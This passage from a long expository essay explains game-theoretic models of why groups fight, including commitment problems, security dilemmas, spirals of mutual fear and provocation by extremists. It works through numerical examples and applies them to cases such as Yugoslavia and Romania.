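The condition becomes simpler if war gives the winner everything that survives. Let d be the share of the revenue that war destroys, and let player 1's chance of winning rise by Δ next year and stay there. For patient players, meaning that w is very close to 1, player 2 attacks if

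Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what player 2 loses by waiting, and the right side is what the war costs.

If war destroys a fifth of the revenue, the threshold for Δ is 0.25. Suppose the new government's chance of winning is 40 percent today and will be 70 percent next year. By fighting now, the minority can expect 48 percent of the revenue (60 percent of the remaining 80 percent). Next year the government could get 56 percent by fighting, so the minority can count on 44 percent at most. It therefore attacks, even though peace would have left a quarter more revenue to share. If the government's chance were going to rise only to 60 percent, it could get 48 percent of the revenue by fighting, and a deal would be possible because the minority might keep as much as 52 percent.

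When war destroys less revenue, much smaller shifts in power become dangerous, because avoiding war leaves less surplus to pay for a deal. If war destroys 5 percent of the revenue, the threshold falls to about 0.053, so a rise in the government's chance of winning from 40 to 46 percent is enough to exceed it.

| Share of revenue that war destroys (d) | Shift in the chance of winning that leads to preventive war (Δ) | First-strike advantage that leads to preemptive war (f) |
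|---|---|---|
| 5% | more than 0.053 | more than 0.026 |
| 10% | more than 0.111 | more than 0.056 |
| 20% | more than 0.25 | more than 0.125 |
| 50% | impossible | impossible |

When d is 50 percent, even a shift from certain defeat to certain victory does not meet the condition. But d is a permanent loss, measured as a share of all the province's future revenue. If the province would recover from a war within ten years, d is much smaller than the damage at the end of the fighting, so the war can cost people who are thinking about the next fifty years less than the visible destruction suggests. The calculation also leaves out the value of the lives lost, unless d includes them.

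### Surprise, and prizes that change the odds

The last column of the table concerns preemptive war. Suppose player 1 wins with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if the other side attacks first. Every possible division of the revenue then leaves at least one side preferring to attack if

2f(1 − d) > d.

Suppose two equally strong communities are dividing revenue. A war would destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the rest. If attacking first raises a community's chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent, each can expect 52 percent of the original revenue from a surprise attack. No split can give both that much, so at least one expects to gain by attacking. If surprise raises the chance only to 60 percent, each can expect 48 percent from attacking, and both do better with an even split.

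Powell shows that this problem has the same structure as the growing army of a new state. A community that decides to negotiate tonight gives up its chance to attack first and leaves that chance to its neighbour. Its restraint shifts power to its neighbour as a year of recruitment would, only faster. Both communities would still prefer an even split to the coming war, which would leave only 80 percent to share. But they have no way to promise that neither will attack during the talks.

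Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a page from an online course, argues that the advantage of striking first rarely outweighs the losses from war, so purely preemptive wars should be uncommon. A smaller advantage can still contribute to a war that has other causes, because it narrows the range of deals that both sides will accept. The argument also assumes that war causes large losses. Militias that can seize a village overnight with little damage to anything they value may need only a slight advantage from surprise to gain by attacking first.

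Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, like the Golan Heights before the war of 1967. A side that gives up such a place will be weaker in later negotiations and may have to give up more. Fearon showed in a 1996 paper, which Powell discusses, that the two sides can still avoid war. If each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the stronger side can keep asking for a little more and the weaker side will keep agreeing, because each demand leaves it no worse off than fighting would.

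War becomes possible when giving something up makes the other side's chance of winning jump, as losing a mountain pass might. In the province, losing the depot could have the same effect. How big the jump must be depends on which side has more bargaining power. If the side giving ground can set the terms, it keeps most of the surplus from peace, and Powell calculates that the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), which is again 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the revenue. If it can only accept or reject the other side's proposals, it doesn't keep that surplus, and any jump can be enough.

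### Why slow change may be safer

Speed matters because a rising power will make large concessions only while it is still weak. In the example where the government's chance of winning rises from 40 to 70 percent, suppose that war would destroy a fifth of the revenue and that next year's revenue is worth 95 percent of this year's. If the shift takes one year, Powell's condition narrowly holds and the minority attacks. If it takes ten years, at three percentage points a year, a deal is possible. The government could hand over about 94 percent of the revenue in the first year and slightly less each year after that, down to 72 percent in the tenth. From then on it could pay 24 percent a year, which is what the minority could still expect to get by fighting. At the outset, these payments together would be worth as much to the minority as a war.

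Few new governments could survive on 6 percent of their revenue, so the deal mainly shows that a bargain is possible in principle. The deal also depends on how much people discount the future. If next year's revenue were worth 99.9 percent of this year's, ten good years would count for little against all the years that followed, and the minority would attack even though the shift was slow. Powell shows that his condition is sufficient for war in the model, but not that it is necessary. Slow erosion is therefore safer than a sudden change of the same size, but not necessarily safe. The argument would best fit a new technology, including AI, that greatly changed the odds before the groups could strike a new bargain.

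Outside the model, the condition is better treated as a source of risk than as a forecast. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

War can also be attractive when power is not shifting. Powell describes a second mechanism, in which the expense of keeping the peace leads to war. If two communities have to maintain militias forever to deter each other, one of them may prefer to fight once and, if it wins, disband its own. For patient communities, this happens whenever war would destroy a smaller share of revenue than the two militias absorb every year. President Eisenhower considered a similar possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely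 "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. The United States kept paying for deterrence, so governments can resist this incentive to fight.

### Governments that are weak only for a while

In the argument so far, the state grows stronger once and stays strong. Fearon's 2004 article deals with governments whose strength rises and falls. In each period of peace, chance determines whether the government is strong or weak. It might be weak because an economy has crashed, a foreign patron has stopped sending aid or a dictator has died. The government decides how much control over a region to share with local leaders, who can rebel only when it is weak.

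A weak government would like to promise autonomy in exchange for peace, but the local leaders know that its weakness will probably pass. If the government can expect to stay strong for a long time after it recovers, the distant threat of another rebellion will not be enough to make it keep its promise. So the local leaders fight while they can. Because the government expects them to rebel whenever it is weak, it has no reason to share power when it is strong.

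Such a war can last a long time. If each side has a 5 percent chance of outright victory in any given year, the average war in the model lasts ten years. In the worst case, neither side can win, but both keep fighting because they get more from the war than they would from losing the region completely. Both would still prefer some divisions of control to fighting. Fearon thinks this explains long insurgencies better than ignorance of the other side's abilities does, since the two sides usually know each other's abilities well after a few years of fighting.

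He compared the model with 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. About 2.3 wars began each year and 1.85 ended, so the number of ongoing wars grew. The wars' length varied greatly by type.

| Kind of war | Number of wars | Estimated median length (years) |
|---|---|---|
| All civil wars | 128 | 7.1 |
| Coups and popular revolutions | 22 | 2.1 |
| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 13 | 2.3 |
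| Anti-colonial wars | 13 | 4.7 |
| "Sons of the soil" wars | 21 | 23.2 |
| Wars in which contraband funded the rebels | 17 | 28.1 |

In a "sons of the soil" war, an ethnic minority on a country's periphery fights the state, which another group dominates, over land or natural resources, often after the state has supported migration into the area. The Nagas and other peoples of northeast India had been fighting for 48 years by 2000. Fearon argues that these wars last because both sides can foresee that the government's own land-poor supporters will press it to break any agreement. Contraband such as opium or diamonds can prolong a war for a related reason. Rebels who earn a living from the war will accept only a generous deal, and the more a government concedes, the more it gains by taking the concessions back later. Once Fearon accounted for the five types of war, which can overlap, a country's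 ethnic diversity, income and level of democracy were of little further use in predicting how long its wars would last.

The wars that followed the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia inspired the theory of emerging anarchy, but they were among the shortest. Fearon suggests that most of the rebels could win early because they had a strong power behind them and faced a weak new state. A commitment problem may still have started these wars, but data on how long wars last cannot show that it did.

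Fearon calls his mechanism a "theoretical conjecture" that fits the record. He found the patterns by sorting the list of wars and looking for what the short and long ones had in common. He writes that he should have set aside a third or half of the cases to check the results. His model also assumes that only the government might cheat, though he acknowledges that governments similarly fear that autonomy will strengthen regional radicals, who will then demand more.

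### Where the model is too simple

A war sustained by a commitment problem alone would end only in victory or when an outside change made promises enforceable. But Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, notes that perhaps a third of civil wars end in negotiated settlements, some without an outside guarantor, and that the parties often seem to have learned something from the fighting.

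His solution combines the two explanations for war. Suppose a government does not know whether a rebel group is weak enough to be destroyed eventually. Weak rebels who accept a modest offer reveal that they are weak, and the government can then cut the offer. Weak rebels therefore hold out, and the government learns how strong they are by fighting them. The longer they survive, the more the government believes that it cannot beat them, until it makes an offer that both weak and strong rebels would accept. So distrust of promises can also prevent the two sides from learning about each other without fighting.

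Powell's basic model treats war as a single random draw that eliminates one side, but real wars consist of many battles and often end with both sides surviving. Fearon describes a model by Bahar Leventoglu and Branislav Slantchev in which a large advantage to whoever attacks first in each battle prevents the two sides from keeping any agreement. Peace becomes possible once the war has destroyed so much that even a successful surprise attack is no longer worthwhile. Destruction on this scale is one way a war could end without a victor or a guarantor, because it solves the commitment problem.

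Treating each group as a single player is a more serious simplification for ethnic politics. Powell relaxes this assumption with a model in which one side's leaders have rivals at home. Suppose a community's leaders take 80 percent of its revenue while they hold power and 20 percent if they lose it. They have a 30 percent chance of staying in power if they make peace, and a 90 percent chance if they fight and win. Each side is equally likely to win the war, which would destroy a fifth of the revenue.

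The other community would concede up to 60 percent of the revenue to avoid this war, far more than the 40 percent the leaders' own community can expect from fighting. But the leaders themselves expect about 23 percent from peace and 30 percent from war, so they choose war. Their rivals at home would pay them to make peace, but cannot credibly promise to keep paying once in power. The commitment problem that causes this war is inside one group, so even a perfectly enforceable treaty between the two communities would not remove it.

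These models also treat commitment as something groups either have or lack. *Peace and War with Endogenous State Capacity* (McBride, Milante and Skaperdas, 2009) treats it as a matter of degree. In its model, two equal groups dispute an income every year. Institutions secure a share s of the income, which the groups split equally whatever their strength, and the groups divide the rest according to how well armed they are. While peace lasts, each group spends (1 − s)/4 of the income on arms. That is a quarter of the income without institutions, and an eighth if institutions secure half of it.

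Peace is possible only if state capacity, s, is above a certain threshold. Less destructive wars raise this threshold, so they make peace harder to keep, as in Powell's model. The threshold also rises when groups care more about the future, which contradicts the usual view that people who expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to cooperate. It rises because a group that eliminates its rival never has to arm against it again, which is close to Eisenhower's worry.

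Institutions other than a modern state can also help. McBride and colleagues give the example of late medieval Genoa, where rival clans had fought on and off for decades. The clans agreed to hire an outsider each year, the podestà, to govern and enforce the law with a small armed force. His force was too small to defeat the other clans even if he sided with one of them. The clans still kept weapons, but apparently fewer than they would have needed without him.

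For frightened groups, a weakness of the model is that its institutions decide who gets what while peace lasts but do nothing to stop an attack. If they secured the entire income, both groups would disarm, and one that secretly bought a few weapons would be almost certain to win. The equations imply that peace could then survive only if next year's income were worth no more than half of this year's. A real police force could come to the victims' aid, so it would do better than state capacity in the model, which works more like a court.

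When groups try to build institutions together, a contribution that leaves the state below the threshold is wasted, so groups that expect war will spend everything on weapons instead. A declining state that starts well above the threshold can lose courts and tax offices for years without a war, while its groups slowly buy more weapons. Once it is only just above the threshold, a small further loss can end the peace, even if the balance of power between the groups has not changed.

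## Why doubt alone can lead to a first strike

Two groups may both prefer peace, now and later, yet attack because neither can be sure the other won't. This differs from Powell's model, in which groups that know everything about each other can still fight because nothing makes them keep their promises once power shifts.

Jervis illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Several hunters have surrounded a stag. If they all stay at their posts, they will catch it and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, so he has no reason to leave unless he thinks somebody else will. But another hunter might not understand the plan, might be unable to resist a rabbit, or might distrust a third man. If the hunters voice these suspicions, they make things worse, since a hunter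 who hears that his companions doubt him has more reason to expect them to leave.

In a stag hunt, a group that learns its neighbour is peaceful no longer has a reason to attack. In a prisoner's dilemma it would still attack, because each side does best by attacking whatever the other does.

People may also overlook that both sides could hold back. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but did not mention the case where neither did. It concluded that Britain should build.

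### How much doubt is too much

Suppose each of the two communities in the province must decide tonight whether to attack the other. The table gives the result for a community, depending on its own choice and its neighbour's.

| | Neighbour waits | Neighbour strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −10 |
| **Strike** | −2 | −6 |

Even a successful surprise attack harms the attacker through deaths, lost trade and later reprisals, so neither community would attack a neighbour that it knew would wait. But waiting is the worst choice if the neighbour strikes.

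Let p be the chance that the neighbour strikes. Waiting gives −10p on average, and striking gives −2(1 − p) − 6p, or −2 − 4p. Striking is better when p is more than 1/3. A community can therefore do better by attacking even if it thinks its neighbour will probably leave it alone.

If a community is so exposed that it would lose 20 instead of 10 by waiting for a blow, the threshold falls to 1/8. Jervis considers this potential loss the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may go after the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. Reducing the loss can make people less likely to act first. When Jervis was writing, one proposal would have guaranteed white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He thought this would make them more likely to stay, because nobody would have to rush to leave before everyone else.

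Poverty can lower the threshold too. *Mutual fear and civil war*, a theoretical paper, predicts more conflict after bad economic shocks, because people then give up less in peacetime earnings when they mobilise. Studies of civil war have also found more conflict after such shocks. In the example, if a failed harvest leaves people with less work to give up, they lose one unit less by striking, whatever the neighbour does. The threshold then falls from 1/3 to 1/6, though nobody has become more hostile.

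*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are usually inadequate models of conflict under anarchy. One simplification in the example is that both communities choose only once, at the same moment. It therefore fits groups that could lose everything in one night better than groups that can survive a raid and then decide how to respond.

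### How fear spreads

The example does not explain why a peaceful community would put the risk as high as a third. If each community knew that the other preferred peace, they could agree to wait. Jervis thought that spirals of fear happen partly because the people involved do not understand them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that even perfectly rational players can fall into such a spiral, starting from a very small doubt about each other.

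Suppose there are ten equally common types of community, numbered from 1, the most aggressive, to 10, the most peaceful. Each community knows its own type but not its neighbour's. Type 1 always strikes. Type 2 strikes if it thinks the risk of being attacked is above 5 percent, and the threshold rises by 10 percentage points with each type, reaching 85 percent for type 10.

Everyone knows that type 1 will strike, so the risk of being attacked is at least 10 percent, which is enough to make type 2 strike. With two types striking, the risk rises to 20 percent, which is enough for type 3. The same reasoning applies to each type in turn until nine of the ten are striking. Type 10 then faces a risk of 90 percent and strikes too. In 81 percent of encounters, neither community is type 1, so they attack each other although both would have preferred to wait.

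If type 2's threshold rises from 5 to 15 percent and nothing else changes, the 10 percent risk from type 1 is no longer enough to make type 2 strike. Type 3 doesn't strike either, because its threshold is also 15 percent. The process stops with one type in ten striking.

A false report of an impending attack can end this peace. If it raises the perceived risk to 16 percent, types 2 and 3 strike. The risk is then 30 percent, which is more than type 4 will tolerate, and the process runs to the end as before. By then the fear is justified, although the report was false. Proving the report false would help only if each community believed that the other had accepted the proof.

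It also matters who hears the report. If only one community hears it, and knows that its neighbour has not, its first three types strike and the process stops there, because the neighbour is behaving as it did before. Over a longer period, however, a misunderstanding that only one side knows about may be more dangerous than one known to both. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to lasting conflict. This is plausible, since a group that doesn't know its neighbour has misread it will take a hostile reply for aggression instead of making allowances for it.

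### When a small doubt is enough

Baliga and Sjöström's model concerns the decision to acquire weapons, but they suggest that it can also describe the decision to attack. Arming costs a player c, and only the player knows how much that is. Having weapons when the other side has none is worth μ, and being without them when the other side is armed costs d. A player who thinks the other will arm with probability p will arm too if

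c < (1 − p)μ + pd.

In the table above, c is 6, μ is 4 and d is 10. A player whose c is below μ will arm no matter what the other side does. If μ is small, there are few such players.

Let F(c) be the share of types whose cost is below c. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone arms, however small μ is, if

F(c)d ≥ c

for every possible cost. A type whose cost is c expects at least the share F(c) of its possible opponents to arm, because all of them find it cheaper to do so. If that share is always large enough to frighten the next type, the fear never stops spreading.

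For example, suppose that d is 10 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Half of all types have a cost below 4, and half of 10 is more than 4, so a player with a cost of 4 will arm. The same is true at every other cost. If μ is 0.008, only one player in a thousand would arm regardless of what the other side did, yet every player arms. If only a tenth of types had a cost below 4, the condition would fail, and the fear could stop spreading before it reached everyone.

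The result depends on a fairly continuous range of types. In an earlier model by Andrew Kydd, which Baliga and Sjöström discuss, states want either war or security, with nothing in between, so if warlike states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. Fear also doesn't spread if everyone knows what one of the two players wants, or if both players are almost certainly of a similar, peaceful type. Uncertainty is likely to be wide about new leaders whom nobody has seen in power.

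The theory can also require people to think many steps ahead. In the example with one dangerous player in a thousand, it takes about two dozen steps of reasoning, each about what somebody else will do, before the most peaceful players arm. Few village councils would reason that far. The theory is more believable when a few steps are enough, or when people can see their neighbours arming and don't have to deduce it.

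In later work, Baliga and Sjöström found that fear doesn't always produce more aggression. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019) shows that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict would do little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression is more likely to back down, which is how deterrence works. Lightly armed groups living close together may well meet both conditions, but a group facing a much more destructive war may not.

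### Whether talking helps

Baliga and Sjöström find that talk can prevent almost all arms races if players who would arm whatever the other does are rare enough. This holds even though every player wants the other to stay unarmed and would say anything to achieve that.

In this solution, the most aggressive and most peaceful players both make conciliatory statements. Players between these extremes, who care most about matching the other side's actions, make hostile statements. If both sides sound hostile, each learns that the other is not an extreme type, and neither side arms. If one sounds hostile and the other conciliatory, both sides arm. If both sound conciliatory, the peaceful players stay unarmed and accept a small risk that the other side is aggressive.

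This works for much the same reason as raising type 2's threshold in the example above. Fear spreads from the most aggressive players to the most peaceful through the players in the middle. Once the middle players have identified themselves by their hostile statements, fear can no longer spread through them to the most peaceful players.

Frightened communities seem unlikely to settle on such a code by themselves, and the model also has an outcome in which each side ignores everything the other says. Even when the code works, peaceful players are sometimes deceived. Baliga and Sjöström compare the insincere conciliators to Hitler, who signed a 1935 naval agreement limiting the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one but did not intend to keep it. They also warn that their results on communication do not apply to a decision to attack if the advantage of striking first seems large. If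 a side would attack even a neighbour it knew to be peaceful, removing its doubts through talk would not prevent the attack.

### How extremists provoke a conflict

Talk can also make conflict more likely. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who wants his own side to be aggressive but can only send a public message, such as a provocative visit to a holy site. He knows how willing his leader is to fight, but the other side does not.

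An extremist can push his own leader toward fighting by provoking the other side, even though everyone knows what the extremist wants and he tells the leader nothing new. He provokes the other side only when his leader is a moderate who would normally hold back but would fight if frightened. The other side understands this and prepares to fight. The leader expects this and prepares too.

The extremist does harm even when he stays quiet. The other side infers from his silence that the leader is not one of the easily frightened moderates. That makes the leader more likely to be a hawk, so the other side becomes warier. Both leaders would be better off without the extremist, even a leader who is just as hawkish, because that leader also prefers a peaceful opponent.

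Baliga and Sjöström's examples include the December 2001 attack on India's parliament by militants whom Pakistan's intelligence agency sponsored. Pakistan's president had been trying to suppress militant groups and had sent troops to the Afghan border. When India mobilised for war, he moved them to the Indian border. Another example, closer to the two communities in the province, is Chicago in 1919, where Black residents had heard that white men were storing guns in their cellars and forming shooting clubs. Irish-American "athletic clubs" then deliberately started trouble, and widespread rioting followed.

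In the model, neither leader can gain by deciding alone to ignore the extremist's provocations, because each expects the other to react. Both could gain by agreeing to ignore the provocations, but they may not trust each other to keep the agreement, and each may fear looking weak.

A group can also use provocation to win over its own people. De Figueiredo and Weingast (2001), in *Vicious Cycles*, consider a radical minority that attacks a dominant group to bring repression on its own community. Because the government cannot easily tell radicals from moderates, it hurts both, and the moderates move closer to the radicals. Suppose the dominant group prefers a policy of 0, the radicals prefer 1, and the moderates prefer 0.4. If each crackdown closes a quarter of the gap between moderates and radicals, one crackdown moves the moderates to 0.55. Any later settlement will then be better for the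 radicals.

A government may recognize that the radicals are trying to provoke repression and still respond, if it expects more attacks and has a fair chance of destroying them. Each crackdown also reduces the moderates' goodwill, so the government has less to lose from the next one. De Figueiredo and Weingast therefore expect the longest cycles of violence where the moderates start out about midway between the government and the radicals. When the moderates are close to the government, it will tolerate occasional attacks to keep their support, and when they are already close to the radicals, the radicals gain little by provoking repression.

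### Rational fear of a massacre

For some groups, the worst outcome is genocide, which is much worse than losing a war. Lake and Rothchild describe a model by Barry Weingast in which a group may choose conflict over compromise if it sees even a small chance of becoming the target of genocide. This can happen even when the other group is not aggressive and the first group thinks aggression is unlikely.

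If a group considers a massacre a hundred times worse than a war, and believes that fighting now would prevent one, it will fight once it puts the chance of a massacre above 1 percent. A neighbour can do a lot to show that it is peaceful and still not persuade the group that the chance is below 1 percent. But if fighting makes a massacre more likely, as it may where armed bands roam among civilians, the same fear is a reason to avoid war.

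Weingast and Rui de Figueiredo later asked where such beliefs come from. Kaufman (2006) summarises their answer in *Symbolic Politics or Rational Choice?*. A leader who is about to lose power provokes ethnic violence to change the political agenda. The public prefers peace but cannot tell which side started the violence, so it reasonably becomes more worried about the other group. It may then support a war because it considers war less dangerous than being caught unprepared.

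Suppose that people think there is a 10 percent chance that their neighbours plan to attack. A border clash is 90 percent likely if the neighbours do plan to attack, and 30 percent likely if they don't, because the people's own leader might provoke one. After a clash, the estimated chance that the neighbours plan to attack rises to 25 percent. The exposed community in the earlier example, whose threshold was 1/8, would therefore wait before the clash but strike after it. If people knew that their own leader had provoked the clash, and that any neighbour would have hit back, they would learn nothing about the neighbours' plans and their estimate would stay at 10 percent.

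De Figueiredo and Weingast applied this to Serbia. According to unsigned student notes on their chapter, Wikisum's *De Figueiredo and Weingast*, they argued that Croatian actions seemed to confirm what Milosevic had been telling Serbs about Croats. If ordinary Serbs had been sure that he was trying to incite the Croats, they would not have reacted with the fear that led them to support him. Kaufman doubts that the explanation applies well to other cases. He finds that in Sudan and Rwanda, uncertainty about whether leaders intended violence explains little of their popular support.

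### Why groups hide the truth, and why a state can get it

All these dangers would shrink if groups told each other the truth about their plans and strength. But the information failures that Lake and Rothchild describe can arise even when a group is honest and has no plan to attack. To persuade its neighbour that it could defend itself, a group preparing for a possible war might have to explain how, and the explanation would help the neighbour defeat it.

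Leaders can be more open with a state than with each other, because the state can reward them for cooperating and protect their communities. The state can also tell each side what it has concluded about the other without sharing the details. For example, a provincial governor who knows where both communities keep their rifles can assure each that the other is not preparing an attack, without revealing where the rifles are.

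Groups stop sharing information openly as they lose confidence in the state. A group that thinks its neighbour is holding back information starts to hold back its own. Emotions make this worse, because people tend to believe they are being open while the other side is hiding something.

Lake and Rothchild say that information failures are everywhere in ethnic relations and that one alone is enough to cause violent conflict. If both claims were true without qualification, there would be far more ethnic war than there is. The argument makes more sense as a claim about the state, which normally keeps ordinary secrecy between groups from becoming dangerous. In the example with ten types, the state might keep a false report from raising the perceived risk from 10 to 16 percent.

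### How peaceful groups can identify each other

Groups without a trusted state can still try to prove they are peaceful by doing something an aggressor would not do. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, calls such acts costly signals and shows that they can work if trustworthy players will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

The numbers from the first example illustrate this in a simpler form. Suppose that fear has brought both communities to the point of striking, so that a peaceful one expects −6. If it could convince its neighbour that it was peaceful, both could wait, and it would get 0, a gain of 6. An aggressive community's payoff from any attack is three units higher, so it expects −3 if both strike. If it could trick its neighbour into waiting, it would attack anyway and get 1, a gain of 4. Handing over mortars, which lowers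 a community's payoff by 5, is therefore worthwhile for the peaceful community but not for the aggressive one, so the neighbour can believe that a community that hands them over is peaceful.

The peaceful community also has to consider that its neighbour may be an aggressor that will strike regardless. If the chance of this is q, the gain from a convincing gesture falls to 6 − 10q for a peaceful community and to 4 − 4q for an aggressive one. At q = 10 percent, the gains are 5 and 3.6, so the gesture has to involve a sacrifice between those two values. At q = 1/3, the gains are equal, and the neighbour can't use any gesture to tell a peaceful community from an aggressive one. For a community that would lose 20 by waiting for a blow, the gains become equal at q = 1/8. The groups most exposed to attack are therefore the least able to reassure others, although they may have the greatest need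 to.

Scholars known as offensive realists think that states must always assume the worst about each other, which would leave little room for reassurance. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This counts against the idea that people always ignore good signs. But the players risked far less than a community that may not survive misjudging its neighbour.

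Groups in a collapsing state may also have little they can give up to show peaceful intentions. A government can scrap missiles or withdraw tank divisions, but the groups Posen describes draw their strength from infantry and cohesion, and they cannot surrender cohesion. A small band that nobody controls can ruin a sincere gesture by burning a farm the next night. The neighbouring group must also be able to confirm that any weapons given up are gone, which is harder if convincing fakes are common.

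Even if everyone believes a group's gesture, it shows only what the group wants now, so it cannot by itself prevent a war over an expected shift in power.

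## Fear, greed or opportunity: the critics and the historical tests

Game theory can show that two groups that both want peace might still go to war, but not how often this has happened. Posen's critics think it has rarely happened, and that most of the wars scholars blame on mutual fear began because somebody wanted to fight.

### Does a security dilemma need two innocent sides?

The historian Herbert Butterfield believed that the greatest war in history could start between two powers both anxious to avoid it, "without the intervention of any great criminals". Roe (2002) argues in *Misperception and ethnic conflict* that the security dilemma is a useful concept because it captures this tragedy. If one side means harm, mutual arming may explain how a conflict got worse, but not why it began.

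Tang (2010), in *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*, which shares its main title with Posen's article, argues that many scholars of ethnic war have misunderstood the concept. Bilgic (2012), in *Towards a new societal security dilemma*, summarises Tang's conditions for a security dilemma: there is anarchy, both sides are accumulating power, and neither intends to harm the other. If either side does intend harm, the spiral of arming can look exactly the same, but Tang does not count it as a security dilemma. He places the early Cold War in this category because, in his view, Stalin's Soviet Union was an aggressor.

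Tang also makes no exception for conquest in the name of safety. A group that seizes its neighbour's land to feel secure has chosen to threaten that neighbour, and he treats that choice as malign whatever the motive.

Intentions are hard to establish, so Roe looks instead at what each side believes it needs to be secure. Suppose each community in the province needs only an assurance that nobody will turn the depot's guns on it. Both can have this, so if they fight, it is because they wrongly believe their needs conflict. But if one community can feel safe only by holding the hill above the other's town, their needs do conflict. Roe calls this "required insecurity" because one side's safety depends on the other's danger.

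In the 2002 article, Roe holds that a real conflict of this kind cannot be a security dilemma, but in *Ethnic Violence and the Societal Security Dilemma* (2004) he allows for degrees. He complains there that scholars have lumped very different conflicts together, and sorts them into "tight", "regular" and "loose" dilemmas. In a tight dilemma, both sides want only security and could both have it. In a regular dilemma, both want only security, but their security needs conflict. In a loose dilemma, at least one side has malign aims. Tang thinks this last category stretches the concept too far.

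Yugoslavia does badly on the strict test. Kaufman (1996), in *An 'international' theory of inter-ethnic war*, cites a survey from around the time of Croatia's 1990 elections. It found that 89 percent of Croatia's Serbs wanted a Yugoslav central government at least as strong as the existing one, compared with 21 percent of Croats. The two groups disagreed about who should govern them, and no exchange of reassurances could have removed that disagreement. (Only 15 percent of Croats wanted complete independence, however, while 64 percent preferred a confederation, so there may have been more room for a compromise than the war suggests.)

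Roe (2000) concludes in *Former Yugoslavia* that applying the security dilemma to the country's wars is "for the most part untenable". Tang calls the Croatian leader Franjo Tudjman an aggressor, but adds that this does not clear Milosevic, whose conduct may have helped to make Tudjman one.

Many other wars would also fail the test, because both sides have to pass it. Even if seven out of ten groups had leaders who wanted only safety, both sides would qualify in 49 percent of randomly matched pairs. The share would presumably be lower among pairs that fight, since aggressive leaders start more wars.

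Roe thinks a small dispute over schooling in Romania comes closest to real misperception. In January 1990, a month after the dictator Nicolae Ceausescu fell, the provisional government announced that it would reorganise schools and universities. Ceausescu had closed most of the Hungarian minority's schools, and Hungarian politicians in Transylvania took the plan as a promise to bring back teaching in their language. Romanian pupils who had to leave their school buildings protested with their parents and teachers. A deputy minister then announced that the university in Cluj would split along ethnic lines.

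Fighting broke out in the Transylvanian city of Tirgu Mures on 19 March. The next day about 5,000 Hungarians faced 2,000 Romanians across a thin police line, and by evening an estimated six people were dead and at least 250 seriously injured. Roe argues that the Hungarians wanted to preserve their identity, that Romanians mistook this for a threat to theirs, and that the weak Romanian state gave neither side a reliable way to make its intentions clear.

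The fighting in Tirgu Mures lasted three days and did not become a war. This fits Tang's argument that a genuine security dilemma does not usually lead states to war. But Romania still had a government and an army, so we can infer little from this case about what would have happened without them.

Scholars have not agreed on a definition of the security dilemma. Bilgic thinks it matters little whether actors are benign or malign, and that researchers should ask how leaders came to believe they could be secure only at others' expense. At the other extreme, Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in a security dilemma.

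The strict definition is useful for deciding whether reassurance could have prevented a war, but much less so for deciding whether fear contributed to it, because it treats a whole group as having a single intention. A leader who wants territory may command soldiers who fear a massacre. The war would fail Tang's test, but the leader might not have been able to fight it if the soldiers had felt safe.

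### Leaders who manufacture fear

The political scientist V. P. Gagnon made the best-known argument that Serbia's leaders created the fear they claimed to be responding to. In *Ethnic Nationalism and International Conflict* (1994–95), he argued that the main threat to these leaders came from other Serbs. Reformers wanted to open up the economy and the political system, and many people who had done well under the old system stood to lose. A conflict with Croats or Albanians drew attention away from reform and allowed the leadership to treat its Serbian opponents as traitors. In March 1991, while the crisis in Croatia was worsening, huge crowds in Belgrade protested against Milosevic's control of the media, and the authorities sent tanks into the streets.

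Ceausescu had used a simpler version of the method. Roe quotes the writer Pál Bodor, who said the Romanian government took measures against the Hungarian minority that were bound to bring complaints, then presented the complaints as an attack on Romania. In the government's account, anyone who asked for Hungarian rights wanted to take Transylvania away.

If leaders manufacture fear, as Gagnon argues, ethnic crises should start when rulers are in danger of losing power, even if their people are safe. If fear comes from the groups' situation, as Posen argues, crises should start where settlements are exposed and the balance of power is changing, whoever is in office. Serbia in 1990 and 1991 fits both predictions, which is one reason the argument about it has lasted so long.

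Some scholars combine the two. According to Bilgic, Kaufman argues that Milosevic deliberately created a security dilemma that at first existed mainly in people's perceptions. Yugoslavia then fell apart, the danger became real, and nobody could stop it.

The defenders reply that leaders can't frighten people about just anything. Lake and Rothchild argue that collective fear of the future is the most common cause of intense ethnic conflict, and that activists and politicians "build upon" this fear. Politicians in many countries would benefit from an ethnic enemy, but few manage to start a war. Milosevic was addressing people whose relatives had died in the massacres of the 1940s, and Croatia really was dismissing Serbian policemen at the time.

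De Figueiredo and Weingast's reasoning about border clashes shows how this could work. In the earlier example, people who saw a 10 percent chance that their neighbours planned an attack raised their estimate to 25 percent after a clash, which was enough to make an exposed community strike first. If they had started at 1 percent, the same clash would have raised their estimate only to about 3 percent, far below the 12.5 percent threshold for striking first, and the provocation would have failed.

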